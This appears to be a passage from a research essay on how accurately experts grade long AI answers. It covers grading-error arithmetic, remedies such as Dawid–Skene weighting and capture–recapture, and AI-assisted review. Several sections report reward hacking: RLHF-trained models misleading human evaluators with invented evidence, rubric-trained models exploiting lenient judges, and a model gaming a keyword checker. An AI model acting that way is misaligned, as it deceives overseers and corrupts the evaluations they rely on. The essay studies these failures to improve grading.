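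A vendor could also hide instructions in the answers it sends to graders, as ICML did with papers, but this can backfire if people notice them. NeurIPS adopted the method in 2026, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer who saw the instruction after converting a paper to a Word document. He initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. The phrases meant to reveal AI use included "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. A match with such a phrase is strong evidence only if the organisers chose it at random from a long list.

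Hidden questions with known answers catch careless graders. They might have caught a contractor who told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. But someone who copies a good model will pass. In Huang and colleagues' study of research reports, the specialists would have scored higher on the hidden claims if they had copied even the first model that challenged them. To expose copying, a vendor would need questions that specialists answer correctly and current models don't, and would have to replace those questions as models improve.

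Supervising graders, in person or on camera, makes cheating harder but is expensive when one comparison takes an hour or more. A vendor could supervise a random sample of sessions and compare how often the same graders agree with a leading model with and without supervision. In the example above, agreement would be 71% in supervised sessions and about 80% in the rest. Copied verdicts always agree with the model, so copying every verdict would raise agreement by 29 points, from 71% to 100%. A rise of nearly nine points therefore implies that graders copied about 30% of their unsupervised verdicts. The estimate would be rough, because people may also grade more carefully when someone is watching.

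## What do grading errors do to benchmark scores and to models trained on the grades?

Suppose graders mark answers as right or wrong and make random mistakes at rate e, whichever model wrote the answer. A model with true accuracy a gets credit for the right answers that graders mark correctly, and for the wrong answers that they pass by mistake. Its measured score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If graders err at random on 18% of answers (e = 0.18), a model that is right 95% of the time scores about 79%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores about 76%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.2, because random errors multiply every gap by 1 − 2e, here 0.64. An 18% error rate is plausible, since physicians' agreement on HealthBench would imply a rate of about 13% if their mistakes were independent.

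The better model should still score higher as long as e is below 50%, but detecting the difference takes more questions. If each model answered its own random set of questions, a true 5-point gap would produce a score difference of two standard errors with about 220 questions per model and perfect grading. With 18% errors, it would take nearly 1,400 per model.

Graders may also pass wrong answers more often than they fail right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers this case for LLM judges, and the same arithmetic applies to human graders. If graders pass 30% of wrong answers and fail 10% of right ones, weak models score too high and strong models score too low. A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%.

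Researchers who know both error rates can calculate the true accuracy from the measured accuracy. The paper suggests estimating the rates from a set of answers that people have labelled, which is a problem when those labels are themselves in doubt. A small mistake in the estimated rates can also shift the result by several percentage points. If a developer assumes 18% random errors when the true rate is 13%, a measured accuracy of 79% is "corrected" to 95%, but the true accuracy is 89%.

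### Wrong answer keys

Unlike a careless grader's mistake, a wrong answer key affects every model that attempts the question. If a share w of the keys is wrong, a model that is always right scores about 1 − w. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers' lowest estimate was that experts dispute 15% of the keys. If all the disputed keys were wrong, a model that is always right would score about 85%.

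As with GPQA Diamond, a score well above that ceiling means either that the model is matching some of the wrong answer keys or that the estimate of w is too high.

Wrong answer keys can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong. Model A is right on 95% of the questions with correct keys and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 85.5%. Model B is right on 88% of the questions with correct keys, but the wrong keys reflect popular misconceptions, and Model B matches 70% of those keys. It scores 79.2% + 7%, or 86.2%.

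### When errors change the ranking

Systematic grading errors don't always change how models rank. If a grader is equally strict with every model, all the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when graders miss more of one model's errors than another's.

Suppose model A makes a crude error in 10% of its answers and model B makes a subtle one in 20%. If graders catch 60% of the crude errors and 20% of the subtle ones, they fail 6% of A's answers and 4% of B's. B therefore scores higher, even though it makes errors twice as often. Grading more answers would make this wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

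*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after correction can lead researchers to name the wrong winner. It advises against assuming that a judge has the same error rates on every model. That advice seems right for human graders too, particularly if they prefer polished work.

The evidence on real rankings is mixed. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. But the models' relative rankings on those benchmarks stayed the same after the researchers removed or corrected the errors.

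*All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) found larger effects when it used noisy labels to pick the best model from each of 18 collections. The chosen model was between 1 and 16 percentage points less accurate than the true best, with a median loss of nearly 4 points. The labels weren't expert grades of long answers, so the size of the loss may not carry over. But an error rate that is harmless when models differ widely in accuracy can be too high for choosing among models that are close.

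### How training selects for missed errors

Grading errors distort a model's benchmark scores, and when the grades are used for training, the errors change the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In another common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

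Both methods repeatedly select answers by their grade. Suppose graders again catch 60% of crude errors and 20% of subtle ones, and training compares these two answers:

| | Errors present | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with crude errors | 5 | 3 |
| Answer with subtle errors | 10 | 2 |

The second answer gets the better grade despite having twice as many errors. At these rates, graders penalise one crude error as much as three subtle ones, so a model could improve its grade by replacing each crude error with two subtle ones. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything, because training reinforces whichever answers graders approved.

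Training on imperfect grades doesn't necessarily make answers worse. An answer with no errors would beat both of these. Selecting for high grades does harm when the model can find wrong answers that get high grades more easily than it can find right ones, for instance because the question is too hard for it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

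### Training on human approval

In the best-known experiment on this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). One task was to answer a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer. The other was to write a program.

For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators usually write only a few simple tests.

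People then judged the outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes per output. Many were teachers, writers, editors or students, but they weren't specialists in the subject of the passages. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience had ten minutes per output.

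| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

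A later re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. It reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage. Because the model usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model had no text to check answers against, training could reward little except persuasive argument.

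The three researchers repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They fixed only this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check everything either.

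The original experiment is still evidence that people approve more wrong answers after a model has trained on a reward that can't detect the truth, but it is poor evidence that this happens whenever developers train on human approval. Its relevance to expert grading depends on how often graders, like the reward model, judge a claim without opening the source. As earlier sections described, they often do, even when they could have looked.

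### Training on rubrics

Developers now also use rubrics to train models in medicine, science and other fields where a program can't check the answer. An LLM judge applies the rubric, and the score becomes the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early example, a model wrote each medical rubric from a question and a reference answer.

In *MetaRubric* (2026), *ConRub-Med* (2026) and *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), models graded answers during training because one run needs far more verdicts than experts could supply. Experts contributed in different ways. *MetaRubric* starts its training on HealthBench conversations from the physicians' criteria and point values. For *ConRub-Med*, models wrote the criteria and two medical experts rated a sample of them. *HuatuoGPT-3* compared its graders with a doctor's labels on 200 items, and the small model used in training had an F1 score of 0.81, compared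 with 0.85 for the larger one used in evaluation. *ConRub-Med* warns that errors in the criteria or the judges can become training signals and reinforce unsafe answers.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger judge. A panel of three more capable models then re-marked the answers using the same rubrics.

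Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its medical verdicts, by the panel's standard. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. The whole panel rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to how much of the later apparent improvement would be false.

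The judges made the same kinds of mistake throughout. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. If a criterion requires both a drug's dose and its daily maximum, but the judge passes answers that give only the dose, training on those grades doesn't reward the model for including the maximum.

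A second problem remained even with the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded the wrong mix of qualities. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults. A model can earn most of the points by writing more, and it loses few points for extra false claims if no criterion mentions them. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a milder imbalance, with 76% of the weight on including things.

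This is good evidence that a rubric score and overall quality can move in opposite directions, but no domain experts made these comparisons. The rubrics came from an automated collection, and models produced both sets of verdicts. The panel matched medical and science experts on single criteria about as well as experts match one another, but that doesn't test its overall preferences. Some of its preference for the original model may reflect a bias against long answers. A stronger test would give physicians time to look things up and have them count the errors in answers from before and after training.

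Training a model on rubric grades doesn't always harm it, at least early on. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria, and the model's scores on a separate test did not fall for eight of the nine types of instruction. The training score rose for three passes through the data and then fell.

### Why noisy grades can still train good models

Training can work well even with inaccurate grades if the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 Python problems and deliberately corrupted its rewards. With probability p, they reversed the test results for a whole group of answers to the same problem, so better answers got worse rewards.

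A reversal turns the learning signal A into −A. The average signal is therefore

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

If a fraction p of pass/fail grades are flipped at random, the expected gap between two models' benchmark scores and the training signal both shrink to 1 − 2p of their normal size. At p = 0.18, the signal has 64% of its normal strength but still points in the right direction. Over thousands of grades, the random errors largely cancel while the signal accumulates.

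With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within about one point of its score after clean training, and with 30% reversed, within about two points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing whole groups is also a relatively mild error. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed 10% of the individual answers or test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to between 0.854 and 0.864. An expert who misjudges one answer out of several makes that kind of error, so the 20% figure probably overstates how much error from expert graders is tolerable.

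Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, using arithmetic problems with known answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to use another format. Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted any answer that was close enough, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving.

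In another run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code and then put an arbitrary number at the end. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse like this even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, because the model can learn to produce more of the kinds it accepts.

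Errors that match the mistakes a model already makes fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Graders who secretly copy a similar model's verdicts could introduce such errors, and collecting more grades from those graders wouldn't average the errors out.

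Expert grades probably contain both kinds of error. One physician's dislike of a certain phrase should have little effect among thousands of grades from many physicians. But if nearly every physician overlooks a false claim, they will keep approving answers that contain it, and training on their grades can make the claim more common.

Developers can partly compensate for random errors by adjusting the training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derived corrections that use the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. These corrections improved results with both artificial and real errors. But Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and that only rechecking the labels helped. The evidence is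 also narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

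## What makes expert grading more accurate?

The simplest remedy for grading errors is to hire more graders and accept the majority verdict. Suppose three graders are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are, which happens with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Huang and colleagues' specialists, working alone, judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. A majority vote among three graders of that accuracy would be correct about 66% of the time, and a vote among five about 70%. Reaching 90% would take about 35 graders.

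Taking the majority vote of several graders improves accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Graders tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more graders doesn't correct a mistake they all make. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. A single worker was right 75.1% of the time. If five such workers made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majorities, of five or six workers on average, were right 80.6% of the time.

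A majority vote is also the wrong rule when graders overlook most errors. The *BMJ* reviewers found about 30% of the planted errors. If three such reviewers worked independently, a majority vote would catch only 22% of the errors, fewer than one reviewer would catch alone. Accepting a flag from any of the three would catch 66%, but it would also let in every reviewer's false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of sound passages, the three together would flag 14%, and someone would have to check those flags.

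### Weighting graders without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careful grader and a careless one equally. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each grader's error rates from the verdicts alone. For graders who mark passages as flawed or sound, it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each passage as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each grader's verdicts with the provisional answers, to estimate how often that grader finds an error and how often they flag a sound passage.
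3. Use these rates, and the overall share of flawed passages, to calculate the probability that each passage is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that 10% of passages are flawed, that one grader flags 80% of the flawed passages, that two others each flag 20% of them, and that all three wrongly flag 2% of sound passages. If only the first grader flags a passage, it has about a 75% chance of being flawed, even though the majority verdict is "sound". Flawed passages that only the first grader flags make up 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 5.1%, of all passages, while sound ones make up 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 1.7%.

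The calculation takes no expert time, but it needs at least three graders. Two graders' verdicts provide only three independent frequencies (how often both flag a passage, only the first does, and only the second does), while the method has to estimate five numbers: the share of flawed passages and two error rates per grader. With three graders, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns.

The method also assumes that graders' mistakes are independent. If most graders miss subtle errors, those passages will be marked as sound in the provisional answers, and the one grader who finds the errors will seem to raise false alarms, as GPT-5 did when compared with Cecil and Freedman's first-round graders. Mixing in a few passages with known verdicts, without telling graders which ones they are, can reveal the problem.

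### Estimating what nobody found

A calculation called capture–recapture can estimate how many errors two graders both missed. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

In the earlier example of 100 passages, two graders each flagged 10, with 2 in common. The second grader found 2 of the first grader's 10, which suggests a recall of 20%. If the second grader's own 10 are 20% of all the flawed passages, the total is

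10 × 10 / 2 = 50

The graders found 18 between them, so about 32 flawed passages remain.

This estimate assumes that the graders work independently, that every flag is correct, and that all errors are about equally easy to find. If both graders notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, they share more flags than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. False alarms make it too high. If each grader had wrongly flagged three passages that the other did not, the corrected estimate would be 7 × 7 / 2, or about 25. The estimate is also unstable because the counts are small. One more shared flag would reduce it from 50 to 33, and Chapman's standard correction for small samples gives 39.

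Cecil and Freedman's first-round verdicts had almost the same proportions as this example, so the formula gives about 20% for the average grader's recall. Their much more expensive adjudication gave 21%. The match is encouraging but must be partly luck, because those graders did raise some false alarms and probably shared blind spots, and these problems bias the estimate in opposite directions.

### Checklists and overall judgments

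An expert giving an overall judgment can respond to anything in an answer, including faults nobody predicted. But the expert may not look for common faults, just as most of the NASA scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study didn't think to check citations.

A checklist can help reviewers catch serious defects. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied debt claims in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although an audit found that 6 had defects serious enough to require rejection. Law students who reviewed such cases with an explicit list of requirements and no AI help rejected 8 of the 11 that had defects this serious. They also had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff average four, so the better result can't be attributed to the list alone.

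Rubrics leave out errors that their writers didn't expect, and perhaps some knowledge that experts can't easily put into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals based on patents and later described the criteria they had used. The researchers then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert. For seven of the nine experts, the model matched their scores less often when the researchers used both their professional background and their stated criteria than when they used the background alone.

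This evidence is only suggestive. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may have been rationalisations, and the small model may have made poor use of the extra text. But the evidence fits the earlier finding that lawyers recovered the intended order of legal answers much better by comparing them in pairs than by using rubrics.

Rubrics and overall verdicts fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. A rubric can cover the known requirements and the most dangerous errors, while the expert looks for other errors and gives a separate overall verdict. If an answer meets every criterion but the expert wouldn't use it, the rubric is probably missing an important criterion.

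### Critiques from AI

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review model-written programs with and without its comments. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. With CriticGPT's help, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone. They also raised more false or trivial objections, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

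In another test, CriticGPT checked ChatGPT training answers that one grader had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person regraded "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and some reviewers may have accepted false criticisms. It still suggests that a critic model is useful for choosing which grades to recheck.

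In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a model in much the same way. They first marked the factual errors in more than a thousand short summaries by comparing each with its source. A model then suggested further errors, which the researchers accepted or rejected. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled error-free, 128 turned out to contain errors. The researchers dropped another 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether the model's suggestions were right.

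How much a wrong suggestion misleads people seems to depend on what they see. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI assistance. This table shows how often workers were right about the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident:

| What the worker saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
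| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Quotations were the only kind of help that made workers more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. A worker can compare a quotation with the sentence, but reasoning that argues for a verdict may be persuasive even when the verdict is wrong. Once the workers had more practice, though, quotations no longer helped, and the full output, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate overall.

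In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but did not rise significantly when it was wrong. They adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time, and their accuracy in those cases may have held up only because many would have got those hard questions wrong anyway.

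These participants weren't necessarily specialists. The best recent evidence from people with relevant training probably comes from the rest of Worledge and colleagues' study. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review court filings with or without an AI assistant, after 80 minutes of training. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended a verdict and quoted the passages it relied on, which students could view in the original document. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time.

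The published rates for the five requirements that had any defects imply these counts:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| False alarms | about 128 | about 70 |

The assistant helped mostly by reducing false alarms. It also helped students find eight more defects, but six of those came from a single requirement. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without it had judged correctly. The task was also well suited to quotations because everything the students needed was in about 55 pages of filings, whereas a physician who grades medical advice may need evidence that the answer doesn't cite.

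Experienced teachers tended to agree more with an AI judge's good scores than with its falsified ones in *EduPanel*, a small study by Dong, Lin and Lee (2026). Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had deliberately changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. For a randomly chosen pair of one falsified score and one good score, there was about a 77% chance that the raters agreed more with the good one.

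The raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the scores that weren't falsified. The real improvement may be smaller, because the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, and no comparison group revised its scores without AI.

An AI's conclusions may help the best experts least. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggested diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain.

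Developers can also divide the work between people and AI. Jain and colleagues let the AI grade the sentences it was confident about and sent the other 280, or 15%, to people. The combined grades were 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the workers' majority votes. Showing workers the quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Dividing the work this way saves people a lot of time, but leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected.

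### Time, sources and single claims

Giving graders more time doesn't guarantee they will find more errors. CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than the contractors, who spent 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote fewer comments without AI help, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had at least a month to judge criticisms of a paper, yet their agreement on whether a criticism was correct was not far above chance.

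Practice may improve accuracy more than taking majority votes does. Individual accuracy among Jain and colleagues' workers rose from 75.1% in the first round of experiments to 82.7% in the third, a bigger gain than majority votes produced in the first round. Some of the rise could be because weaker workers dropped out.

Access to sources helps most when somebody has already found the relevant passage. Showing workers a list of search results made no detectable difference, but adding selected quotations helped. Searching can help AI graders too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of long factual answers, with errors inserted into one answer of each pair. A simple GPT-4o judge picked the answer without inserted errors 63% of the time, or 81% with web search. But more detailed instructions alone raised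 its accuracy to 78%, and search then added only two points. Human non-experts were right in 77% of the comparisons they didn't call a tie.

Splitting an answer into claims makes a grader consider every sentence and makes disagreements easier to locate. But a claim can lose its context. "Give half the usual dose" may be right for a patient with kidney disease but look wrong on its own. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI checker compared single claims with five short passages from medical guidelines. Only 45–51% of the contradictions it reported were real errors, so an expert who reviewed them all would spend about half the time on false alarms. Two such checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505).

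Claim-by-claim checking also can't find what an answer omits, because there is no claim to check. Models can also do worse with this method than when they consider the whole text. In Peisakhovsky and colleagues' tests, models that checked separate claims had an average F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for models that reasoned about the whole summary.

Some checks don't need an expert's opinion. A grader can run a program, recalculate a total, or compare a sales forecast with later sales, and software can check whether a cited case exists. These checks are inexpensive and don't depend on what an expert happens to notice. But they cover only part of most long answers, and they may be faulty, like the SWE-bench tests that rejected correct code. Real-world outcomes also involve luck, since a patient may recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice.

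### Keeping disagreement in the labels

All these remedies assume that a correct verdict exists. Lin and colleagues argue that disagreement between experts can reflect real differences in professional judgment. Two investors might understand a business proposal equally well and still disagree about how innovative it is. Forcing them to agree, or recording only the majority verdict, hides the fact that competent people differ.

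A developer can keep that information by recording the spread of verdicts. If seven of ten physicians would accept an answer, the label is 0.7 and not simply "acceptable". Suppose an LLM judge predicts that a share q of physicians would accept it, and the developer scores the prediction by its squared distance from each physician's verdict. The average penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

This is lowest when q = 0.7, so the judge does best by reporting the disagreement accurately. The drawback is that precise labels require many graders. Two graders can produce only labels of 0, 0.5 or 1, and even with ten, the standard error of a label near 0.7 is about 14 percentage points.

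Factual errors aren't matters of opinion. If one physician in ten notices that an answer recommends ten times the safe dose, averaging the grades into a label of "90% acceptable" is wrong, because only that physician graded the answer correctly. It makes more sense to settle such a dispute with evidence, and to keep the spread of grades for questions such as whether an answer is too blunt. Where medicine has no settled answer, the label can record that.

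Some disagreement about values is not worth keeping, since Lin and colleagues acknowledge that experts change their own judgments over time. Experts who disagree and repeat their verdicts a few weeks later probably hold different standards, but if their verdicts change at random, averaging them is the right response.

### Grading one long answer

Suppose a developer wants a dependable grade for a three-page medical report with about 40 checkable claims. Three specialists could grade it as follows:

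| Step | Who does it | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write criteria, including the most dangerous errors | Specialist A | 0.5 |
| Check citations and calculations | Software | 0 |
| Read the report with access to sources and mark errors | Specialists B and C, separately | 3 |
| Give an overall verdict | Specialists B and C, separately | 0.5 |
| Suggest further errors, with quotations from sources | AI checker | 0 |
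| Rule on 18 passages, at 10 minutes each | Specialist A | 3 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

Graders B and C submit their work before anyone sees the AI's suggestions, so the AI can't influence their verdicts. A then reviews about 14 passages that somebody flagged and 4 randomly chosen passages that nobody flagged. A sees the quotations but not who raised the objection, which makes it harder to defer to a colleague or to the AI. The 4 unflagged passages are too few to tell us much about one report, but over many reports they show how often everyone misses an error. Capture–recapture provides a second estimate, using only the errors that A upholds.

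The developer can measure B's and C's recall by planting two errors in each of 20 reports and removing the errors before the final scoring. With 40 planted errors, a measured recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

The times are rough assumptions, and difficult claims would take longer. Checking all 40 claims would take about 17 hours at the 25 minutes per claim that Huang and colleagues' project needed. Seven hours of grading would cost $910 at the $130 an hour that Cecil and Freedman paid their medical experts. Grading 500 reports at seven hours each would take 3,500 hours and cost $455,000. A developer who can't afford that could grade a random 50 reports this way for $45,500, use a cheaper method on all 500, and correct the cheaper scores by how much the two methods differ on those 50.
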